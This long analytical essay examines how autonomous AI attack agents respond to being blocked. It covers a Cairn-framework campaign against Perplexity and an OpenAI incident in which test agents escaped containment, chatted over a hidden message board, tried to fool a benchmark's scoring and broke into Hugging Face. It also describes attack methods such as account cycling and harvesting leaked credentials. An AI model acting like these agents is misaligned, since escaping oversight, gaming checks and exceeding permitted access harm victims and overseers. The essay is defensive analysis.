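Perplexity's software refused to fetch internal addresses. The agent then tried several ways of disguising the same destination, and they all failed. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explained why in comments published in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The software worked out where each request would really go and checked that destination at the moment of connecting, so it refused the disguised requests too.

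The agent had more success against the rate limits. Each time an account reached its limit, the agent switched to a newly registered one. By November 4, the attacker had used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, so no single account showed the full extent of the probing. The limits may have slowed the campaign, but they didn't stop it.

Creating new accounts did not help the agent gain extra privileges or reach other customers' data. Perplexity's systems checked whether the account making each request was authorised to access what it requested, and a new account had no more rights than the previous one. Perplexity credits these authorisation checks and its checks on outgoing requests with blocking every probe. The agent could get around a rate limit by signing up again, because the limit depends on who is making the request, but both of these checks depend on what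 the request would reach.

The agent also guessed at the names of secret and configuration files in Perplexity's cloud storage. Markovic reports that Amazon's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 different names over 14 hours, and that the agent opened no private files. In the fastest sweep, it tried about 28,000 guessed API routes, the addresses through which programs call a service. Any scanner with a long enough list could have made these guesses. An agent may have written the list and decided when to use it, but we can't tell from the requests alone.

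Perplexity has an interest in this account, in which its defences held and its own product, Perplexity Computer, raised the alarm. Only Perplexity could check most of it. The outcome seems plausible, because the controls the company describes would stop these techniques if they worked as described. It is less clear why the probing ended. The agent may have run out of techniques to try, or the operator may have decided that the other targets were more promising.

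### Facts, intents and dead ends

Perplexity's security team traced the campaign to a server while the attack was still going on. The attacker had secured the server poorly, leaving 207 ports open. On 29 of them, anyone could browse file listings, which covered more than 10,000 files in total. The team found scripts, logs and the working folders of an agentic framework called Cairn.

Cairn is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. The operator gives Cairn a goal, and Cairn then keeps a graph, or network of linked entries. Agents add what they learn to the graph as "facts" and receive the remaining work from it as "intents". In this campaign, each worker agent ran in a container (an isolated software environment) with a browser, network access and a version of Linux built for security testing.

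In a framework like this, an agent that fails can record what it learned as a fact, and another agent can start from that fact hours later without having seen the original attempt. The record also survives if an agent crashes or reaches its context limit.

In one campaign, a single worker created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes, with up to 14 running at once. Perplexity also counted 37 conclusions in which the agent had marked a line of attack as a "dead end". Later tasks used 19 of these as starting points for something new.

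Returning to a dead end can make sense when new information turns up. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's page that its account can't open, and records it as a dead end. Six hours later, another agent finds a password. The locked page is now one of the most useful facts in the record because it shows where to try the password. A human tester with good notes would do the same, but might well have forgotten the page or stopped work by then.

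The figure of 19 includes every task in which an agent went back to a failure, whether or not it overcame that failure. In some of those tasks, the agent may have repeated the same mistake.

These numbers probably don't describe the attack on Perplexity. *Взломщик, который не устаёт и не сдаётся. Perplexity столкнулась с автономной кибератакой* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, places the 276 tasks in one of the parallel campaigns and attributes the working material on the server to two campaigns against other organisations. Perplexity's logs show which attempts it blocked and what arrived next. If SecurityLab is right, the attacker's files show how an agent dealt with failure, but mostly against other organisations. Both sources are consistent with an agent that failed, took notes and came back, but neither proves that this happened in an attack on a single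 target.

### The two other companies

The agent seems to have done much better against the other two targets. Perplexity warned them on November 4 and hasn't named them. The goal in all three campaigns was to get access through Bedrock to two of the latest AI models.

At the first company, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. Somebody had deleted the token from the code, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. According to The Hacker News, the related attacks obtained cloud credentials at both companies.

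Deleting a credential from a file only hides it. The effective response is to cancel the credential so that any copy no longer works. Whoever deleted the token may have thought that deleting it was enough.

The press accounts differ on how certain these breaches are. Markovic's headline says the agent compromised both companies, while The Hacker News uses "reportedly". SecurityLab adds that Perplexity couldn't independently confirm how far the agent got. Perplexity had no access to the victims' systems, and the account of the breaches comes mainly from the agent's own files.

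Such files may be unreliable because the model that writes the entries is working toward a goal and may describe a partial result as a success. It may find a key and record it as a working cloud credential without testing it, or test it on something harmless and treat it as opening everything else. The key could also belong to an empty test account or be a decoy. Other agents can then build on the recorded claim, and later entries that only repeat it add no evidence.

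On the other hand, an agent with real administrator control of a workspace can copy out data that exists nowhere else, which is hard to invent. The server held extracted material as well as notes, and Perplexity took the records seriously enough to warn both companies. Most likely, the agent did gain some access at each, and only the companies can tell how much.

The operator was attacking several companies at once, rather than moving on to weaker targets after the agent failed at Perplexity. Any of these companies could supply the same access, so a block at one didn't have to change the attacks on the others.

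### Cairn and similar frameworks

Other attackers have used Cairn with more success than the one at Perplexity. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably in malicious use, and many others that seemed to belong to legitimate testers. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups of attackers were using Cairn by October and had hit more than 100 organisations.

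Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that one Chinese-speaking group gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations it attacked. That is roughly half at best, since the group may have had other targets that nobody has identified. This suggests that Perplexity's experience was better than average. The figures don't separate the agents' first-attempt successes from those that came only after a failure.

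A case from November comes closer to showing a successful change of method. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes agents that tried unsuccessfully for a day to break into a medical imaging application, then got in with a zero-day. If the agents found that flaw themselves, public vulnerability information may have had little to do with their success, because a zero-day normally has no advisory. This is worse for defenders than if the agents had looked up a known flaw, since nobody could have installed a patch in time.

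Google has named several other frameworks, including Hexstrike and PentAGI. Hexstrike has a separate memory system and resembles Cairn in its basic design. Matthews reports that attackers used a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Scanning comes before any attempt to break in, so this shows little about how the tool handles a block. Matthews also reports that Cairn appeared in intrusions against targets including US aerospace organisations. In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders advice on intrusions that used ARTEX and similar frameworks.

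Most of these agents are penetration testing tools or descendants of them, which helps explain why they handle failure so well. Clients pay testers to keep going after an attempt is blocked, so a tool that stopped at the first block would be nearly useless. The same persistence is equally useful to criminals, and it would be difficult to remove without ruining the tool for testers.

Attackers also build their own frameworks. CyberInsider, summarising Google's report on the third quarter of 2026, describes agentic systems that can scan targets, troubleshoot failures and collect credentials without help. One criminal group used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. "Troubleshoot" could mean fixing a bug in the agent's own script or finding a way round a defender's filter. Only the second is a response to being blocked, although both probably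 require much the same skills.

### Pivoting after success

People often call agents adaptive when the agents have met little resistance. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives a detailed example, an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intrusion involved four pivots, which are moves from one system to another using access gained on the first.

The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing data-analysis notebooks, on a publicly accessible server. The attacker then moved to a cloud account, a store of secrets, a gateway server, and finally an internal database. The work on the gateway server and the database took 113 seconds, across eight parallel sessions.

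Clark's timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32, nearly 70 minutes, although he says the whole attack took under an hour. About an hour passed between the start of the search for credentials and the first use of a credential in the cloud. A person could have looked at the results and decided what to do next in that time. The case that an agent was acting is much stronger for the last two minutes.

Clark infers from the style of the commands Sysdig recorded that an agent issued them. One block of commands opened with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", which looks like a model's planning that ended up in its output. The commands also formatted their results so that a program could easily split them up, and later commands reused values from earlier replies. Clark accepts that a good human programmer might do any one of these things, but argues that all of them together, at that speed,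 point to a model. The inference is reasonable, but Sysdig sells intrusion-detection software and was announcing the first such case it had captured.

The agent asked for specific tables by name, although nothing on the gateway server identified the application behind the database. Clark concludes that the model guessed the names from its general knowledge of similar applications. This part of the argument is weaker, because the agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before it opened the first one and may have read the names there. That would also explain why it asked for a table that doesn't exist in the application Clark thinks the model based its guesses on.

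Clark makes the broader claim that an agent copes better than a script with surprises such as a missing file or a refused login. That's probably right, and Perplexity's account supports it to some extent. The Sysdig intrusion hardly tests it, because Clark doesn't record a defender blocking anything, and each pivot followed a success. The attacker sent 12 cloud requests from 11 network addresses in 22 seconds, but even this seems to have been the normal setup and not a reaction to a ban.

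Pivoting and recovering from a block use some of the same abilities, since in both the agent has to read an unexpected result and choose a next step that fits it. But a successful attempt usually gives the agent what it needs for that step, such as a password or a list of names. A blocked attempt often returns almost no information, so the agent has to come up with the next idea itself or look for one.

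### Applying the evidence test

None of these cases combines a block, a lookup of public vulnerability information and a change of method that resulted from the lookup.

| Case | Did a defender block an attempt? | What changed afterwards? | Did the agent look up public vulnerability information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes, many times | Variations and new accounts | No lookup documented |
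| The two other companies | Probably, though a "dead end" need not be a block | New tasks that started from earlier failures | No lookup documented; the agent searched public code for credentials |
| Medical imaging application | Attempts failed for a day, for unclear reasons | The agents used a zero-day | No lookup documented |
| Sysdig's intrusion | No block documented | Pivots after successes | No lookup documented |
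| Hexstrike | No block documented | The agent switched tools | No lookup documented |
| exploit_agent | No block documented | New exploits after new patches | Yes, it compared code before and after each patch |

In the second row, the agent did consult public material. It searched public code repositories and their histories, and unpacked published software packages. The Hacker News also reports that when something blocked the agent's simple download tool, the agent switched to an automated web browser to collect publicly available material about how a service worked.

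Still, the agent was looking for secrets that people had left exposed and for descriptions of the service, not for advisories or research on flaws, which are the usual kinds of vulnerability information. Publishing fewer advisories wouldn't have affected that search.

At Perplexity, the agent probably didn't need to look anything up. Its techniques have been publicly documented for years, so a current model would have learned them in training. Public security writing very likely shaped the attack through that training, and defenders can't undo this by withholding new advisories.

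Agents may look up public vulnerability information after being blocked even though no such lookup has been documented, because the evidence is incomplete. An exposed server holds only the files its operator left there, and victims usually see even less. Agents with web access and a good record of their failures have everything they need for such a lookup. But in the attacks described in most detail, they relied on varied attempts, spare accounts, leaked credentials and general knowledge.

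### Where the loop breaks

Every step of the loop depends on a model's judgement, and mistakes at an early step carry over into later ones.

The most common problem is probably that agents misread errors. The agent in Sysdig's case discarded the error messages from most of its commands, apparently to keep clutter out of the model's input. An empty result could then mean that a file didn't exist, that the agent had no permission to read it, or that it had mistyped the name. The agent also cut some results off after 30 or 40 lines, so it never saw anything further down. This saves time in a fast attack where nearly everything works, but in a long attack against a careful defender, the agent would lose much of what it could learn from a block.

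An agent that mistakes a brief network fault for a block may abandon a method that would have worked, while one that mistakes a sound defence for a filter that rejects only certain wordings will keep rewording a request that can't succeed. Something like the second mistake may have happened with Perplexity's link-fetching features. After a few disguised links had failed, a skilled person might have suspected that the software was checking the real destination and stopped. The agent may never have reached that conclusion, or it may have reached it and tried the remaining variations anyway because they took almost no effort.

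Agents also repeat work. The 3,681 lookups in Perplexity's storage covered more than 3,300 names, so up to a tenth may have repeated names the agent had already tried. Some repeats may have been sensible, for instance if the agent tried the same name in two places. With 14 tasks running in parallel, one agent can start on something that another is about to rule out. A shared record reduces this repetition, but only if the agents describe the same failure similarly enough to recognise it.

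The wasted work uses computing time, which is cheap. The bigger problem for the operator is that it makes the attack easier to detect. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts found that tools of this kind give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Perplexity's platform detected the campaign nine days after it started, on the day the fast sweeps began, and had not flagged the quieter exploration before then.

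False reports of success do a different kind of harm, because they stop the agent from looking for alternatives. An agent that has wrongly recorded a credential as working will spend its next tasks trying to use it. When those tasks fail, it may attribute the failure to the target's defences and look for ways round a block that doesn't exist. A framework can guard against this by having a second agent test each claim before it is recorded as fact. This works well for claims with a clear test, such as whether a password opens an account, but less well for vaguer ones, such as whether the agent has reached real customer data or a convincing imitation.

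## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: activity that continued after a repair

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents were taking ExploitGym as an internal test when they got past the company's containment and monitoring and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Days earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken over part of its research systems, and it had repaired the damage. That repair gives the case a block with a known date. Because the agents were its own, OpenAI also had detailed records of what followed, including the agents' reasoning, which a company under attack can rarely read.

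OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on August 26. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, published a review. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focused on July 7 to July 13.

### Warnings in May and June

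OpenAI's agents did their training and test tasks in isolated environments. Many had no internet access but could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Many agents shared the same copy, which could reach the internet because it had to fetch packages.

On May 8, during a training run, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online by breaking into Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. On May 12, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By May 26, some had reached the internet through Artifactory.

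Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, merges the first two events into one model's work on a security test. The technical report puts them four days apart, and neither task was related to security.

An internal OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

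### The repair

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that day and restarted its security tests on July 7.

Other accounts date the repair differently. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) puts the whole repair under July 4, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilt service under July 8. July 5 and 6 are the best-supported dates because the technical report gives times to the minute and Axios also has the work finished by July 6.

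OpenAI blocked access to the part of Artifactory that contained the flaw and stopped giving new tasks the credential that agents had misused. Axios and Willison both write that OpenAI patched the flaw, but only JFrog could supply a proper patch, and it had just heard about the problem.

The block worked against the route it was meant for. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Attempts to gain administrator rights failed on July 9, and agents didn't regain them until July 13, when they used a different, previously unknown flaw.

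The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. The responders of June 27 had known, but the information hadn't reached those leaders.

The repair left most of the causes in place. The restarted agents had the same goal, a passing score on ExploitGym, and many had tasks that nobody had solved. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's designers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. The agents also still shared one copy of Artifactory, which was still connected to the internet.

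### How the activity returned

An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The tests were paused for part of that time, so the repair probably delayed the agents by much less than 47 hours. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started running at about 21:00 on July 7, about three hours before the agent reached the website.

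Later that day, an agent started a new message board, using a different mechanism from the old one. OpenAI dates the board to 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because the agent had discovered about seven hours before its first message that it could write to a shared space. It spent those hours testing this and concluding that its own task was impossible. Its first message asked for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

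The agents that built another meeting place after July 7 were new, and the old notes were gone. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that knew about the repair. The new agents seem to have come up with the same idea because they were in the same situation as the earlier ones.

The later agents may also have learned some of this behavior in training. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Wiping a server can't remove habits that a model has already learned. The case therefore doesn't fit well with the idea of an adaptive campaign, in which earlier failures shape later attempts. The later agents got past a repair, perhaps without ever learning that it had been made.

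### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had identified Hugging Face as a likely host of material related to ExploitGym and carried out the attack to find test solutions.

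Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were looking for information about the scoring system in order to fool it. Within hours of the main board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the assigned flaw, and they expected to fail that check.

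The investigators had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main reason per agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt could also show how the scoring worked. Still, their explanation is better than OpenAI's first one, because agents that can already produce every answer have little reason to steal them.

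The agents attacked another company to get around a check they wrongly assumed was part of the test. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so they could have submitted their answers on July 8 and passed.

The impossible tasks were a major factor. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part. Most carried on, and some cited the other agents' behaviour as a reason. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

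### From Hugging Face back to OpenAI

The accounts also differ on when the intrusion began, mainly because they date different events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The reconstruction starts with the agents taking over a test application, run by another company's customer, that they later used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to July 11–13.

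A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The attack had therefore already shrunk when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

At 08:46 UTC that same day, agents regained administrator control of OpenAI's Artifactory. Hugging Face recorded the intruders' actions until 14:14, so the agents were probably pursuing both targets at once rather than changing targets after a block.

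Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not say who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, a day after an alert about its internal systems.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An agent also solved its assigned task in the intended way three minutes before the shutdown began.

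In a separate test that day, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory, so they didn't have to find a new flaw. Cleaning up after such an incident requires looking for what the intruders left behind as well as how they got in.

### Did the agents look anything up?

The agents used public material several times, but no single event meets all three conditions of the evidence test.

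| Event | Was there a block? | What happened next? | Did the agents consult public material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of July 5 and 6 | Yes | New agents reached the internet and built another board | No lookup documented before they got back online |
| Refused internet connection, July 9 | Yes | The same agent got out by another route | No lookup documented |
| Expected check on answers | No, the check didn't exist | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Yes, the ExploitGym paper and code |
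| Revoked access at Hugging Face, July 13 | Yes | Some agents waited; one reported the route dead | No lookup documented |
| Escape to the underlying machine, July 19 | None documented | Agents gained full control of it | Yes, a public exploit for a recent flaw |

The agents couldn't have learned of the Artifactory flaws from advisories, because they found the flaws before the public notices appeared. JFrog describes the flaws as previously unknown. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's entry for one of them, is dated July 27. A day later, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI for eight flaws.

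On July 8, an agent reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Many ExploitGym tasks involve flaws in Chrome's JavaScript component, so the agent was probably looking for help with its task. It had already got out by then, so it can't have used the bug tracker to do so. The visit suggests that agents turn to public vulnerability information as soon as they can reach it.

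The July 19 event comes closest to passing the test. Agents found that the machine they were running on had a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained full control. The agents clearly used an n-day, and OpenAI could have prevented this by installing the update. But neither the technical report nor the passage of the Black Hat talk that Willison quotes mentions a defender stopping an earlier attempt, so the agents may simply have chosen the easiest next step.

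It's also unclear how much the public exploit added. OpenAI describes it as the step that let the agents spread through the connected systems, but its table of events lists agents reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, before agents gained full control of the machine at 15:59. Different agents may have followed different routes, in which case some of the damage didn't depend on the public exploit.

The agents reacted less impressively to Hugging Face's lockout. One got an error that can mean a service is overloaded, assumed it was, and decided to wait. Another found that its credential no longer worked and wrote on the board that this line of work was dead. In the examples Wijk and colleagues give, no agent looked for a new flaw. Most of the strongest coordinators had already stopped by then, so these reactions may not show what the group could have done at its peak.

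### Rewards for getting round a broken tool

After the incident, OpenAI searched the recorded reasoning from its reinforcement learning runs for similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

OpenAI found that the models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, particularly when a tool or internet access was missing or broken, and that they sometimes earned a reward for it. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more permissions than it should have, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI tries to fix broken tasks but says it can't catch all of them in training runs of this size.

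A deliberate restriction can look just like a broken tool to an agent, so a model that has been rewarded for working around broken tools may well treat a defender's block as another fault to work around. This would help explain why the agents so rarely gave up.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. The behaviour became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the accidental rewards. It had also deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the accidental rewards were one influence among several.

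Persistence also depended on how OpenAI ran the agents. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. In a later experiment, the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This is encouraging for companies whose agents might misbehave by accident, but that setup offers less protection against a criminal, who can write instructions that encourage the behaviour.

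### Whose account this is

These agents had advantages that few attackers had in July 2026. They ran with reduced safeguards and without the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous security work in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

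Most of the account also comes from the company responsible, which had legal reasons to be careful about what it wrote. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier in the week the technical report came out. The technical report does include embarrassing facts, such as the June 27 decision to let the test continue. Hugging Face's records independently support the part about its own systems.

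The outside review by Wijk and colleagues is valuable, but its scope did not include the events of July 19, and the reviewers saw only one agent's record from before the repair. The details of the repair and the agents' use of the public Linux exploit are among the most important questions here, and the information about them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because there were about 1,300 very long records, they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

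Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told each agent to use only its assigned flaw and warned that any other method would fail. If so, a careless prompt probably didn't cause the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the warning may have contributed to their fear of the scoring check.

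## What patching and blocking can and cannot do

In July 2026, OpenAI closed the route its responders knew about, but within two days an agent had reached the internet by a different one. Cases like this have encouraged the general claim that patch-and-block defence fails against agents that adapt. This kind of defence responds to each known method by fixing the flaw or blocking the activity that used it.

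Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on patching. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that organisations must move beyond patching and assume attackers will exploit something. CISA's December 1 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), still puts prompt patching near the top of its advice. According to CISA, agentic frameworks let attackers hit more organisations and try a wider variety of paths into each, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target.

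A patch can fail to stop an agent if it arrives too late or closes only one of several routes. A short calculation helps with each problem.

### How long a known flaw stays open

Suppose a company installs a patch 20 days after its release. If the first working exploit appears on day 15, attackers have 5 days to use it against that company. If the exploit appears on day 1, they have 19. In general:

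exposure = day of installation − day of the first exploit

If the company installs the patch before anyone has an exploit, its exposure is zero.

If the company halves its patching time to 10 days, exposure to the slow exploit falls from 5 days to zero, and patching any faster gains nothing. Exposure to the fast exploit falls from 19 days to 9, and each further day saved removes another day of exposure. So when models can write exploits in hours, fast patching becomes more valuable, even though it is less likely to be enough.

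Fast patching can't remove all exposure, however. If attackers start exploiting a vulnerability a week before its patch is released, even a company that installs the patch on release day has been exposed for that week.

A flaw can also stay exposed for a long time without anyone attacking it. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's figure is 1.4%, which is six times higher but still small. Attackers probably ignore most flaws partly because building an exploit used to take a specialist's time, so the share may rise as agents make exploits easier to build.

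### Real patching times

A typical company takes much longer than 20 days to patch a flaw fully. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the telecoms company's annual breach report, puts the median at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 in 2024. It also reports that organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%.

Other measurements give very different numbers. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for the rest. Moody's, the credit rating agency, used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. By contrast, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days between detecting a known-exploited flaw and closing it. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security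 company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of fixes.

These figures measure different things. The 9-day figure is counted only from when a scan detects the flaw, and it probably leaves out flaws that are still open. Moody's counts from disclosure, and Verizon's figure is for complete patching, which presumably means fixing every affected machine. The longer figures are more relevant here, because an agent that can check every machine needs only one that the company missed.

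Exploits often appear well within these times. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days, and five more groups within seven. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

If an exploit appears on day 4 and the patch is applied on day 43, the system is exposed for 39 days. If the exploit had taken 59 days, as WannaCry did in 2017, the patch would have been in place first and the exposure would have been zero. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of flaws, but it shows how a patching process that was once fast enough can become too slow when exploits appear sooner.

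Averages also hide the machines that nobody fixes. In the Qualys data for 2025, 35% of affected installations were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. No fix was expected for about 9%, or 47 million installations. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) gives data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of the open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. These percentages make patching look slower than it is, because a count of open flaws leaves out the ones companies fixed quickly. But an attacker looking for an open flaw today still finds mostly old ones.

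Companies closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year of the Qualys data, but the number of affected installations grew by 78%, to 527 million. Qualys may have scanned more machines, which would explain part of that growth. CISO Platform, another summary of Verizon's report, gives a figure that avoids this problem. The median organisation had 16 known-exploited flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier.

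Verizon suggests that these data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human approval. Abbasi agrees and concludes that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells. The data don't fit a fixed limit very well, because patching got faster in both 2023 and 2024 and slowed only when the workload jumped. Automation may still be the right answer, because there is more work than people can do.

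Some companies delay patches deliberately. In a Chainguard survey of 1,300 security leaders, large companies mostly blamed disruption to their operations and competing priorities, while smaller ones blamed the difficulty of testing patches (*66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, The IT Nerd, 2026). Chainguard sells software with the fixes already in it, so it benefits from alarming answers, but the reasons are believable. A hospital that installs an untested update on release day, for example, may cause an outage itself.

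### Closing one route out of twenty

A route is any way into a system, such as an unpatched flaw, a leaked password or a badly configured server. Even instant patching wouldn't help with routes that have no patch, such as a leaked password.

Suppose a company has 20 possible routes, each with a 5% chance of being open, and that whether one is open has no bearing on the others. The chance that a particular route is closed is 0.95. The chance that all 20 are closed is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one is open is therefore:

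1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it possible to compare what different defences achieve.

| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| 20 routes, each open with probability 5%, and the attacker tries them all | 64% |
| The attacker gives up after three routes | 14% |
| The defender closes one of the 20 for certain | 62% |
| The defender halves the 5% on every route | 40% |
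| The defender exposes only five routes | 23% |
| A shared barrier behind all 20 routes holds nine times in ten | 6% |
| The shared barrier, with the 5% halved as well | 4% |

The first two rows show why a persistent agent is dangerous even without special skill. The company is equally secure in both, but an attacker who tries everything is more than four times as likely to get in as one who stops after three failures. This fits CISA's description of frameworks as giving attackers more paths rather than new flaws. That description isn't always right, though, since agents using Cairn reportedly got into a medical imaging application with a zero-day.

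Patching a single flaw barely changes the total, which is the strongest argument against a defence that only reacts to the latest attack. Patching every route more reliably helps much more, but a barrier that every route has to pass helps most. To bring the total down to 6% through patching alone, the company would have to cut the 5% on each of the 20 routes to about 0.33%.

The table also supports CISA's advice to put fewer systems on the public internet. Removing 15 of the 20 routes lowers the overall risk more than halving the risk on each one does, and nobody has to keep patching a server that attackers can't reach. For a single flaw, CISA suggests that a company that can't patch promptly consider taking the system offline or adding some other protection.

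### When routes aren't independent

Real routes are not independent, because the same team usually maintains all of them, with the same habits and budget. In the extreme case, where all 20 routes are open or closed together, the chance of getting in is 5%, compared with 64% if they were independent.

It is more realistic to assume that companies differ. Suppose nine companies in ten are careful and leave each route open 1% of the time, while one in ten is careless and leaves each open 41% of the time. The average is still 5%. An attacker who tries every route has an 18% chance of getting into a careful company and is almost certain to get into a careless one, which averages to about 26%. The 64% figure is therefore too high for most companies and too low for the careless ones. This difference between companies also explains why an attacker with many possible targets can do well by moving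 on quickly, while one who wants a particular company's data has to be persistent.

Routes also depend on each other when servers run the same software. A new flaw in PHP opens a route on every server that runs it, and the same update closes all of them. The calculation counts these as separate routes when they should count as one.

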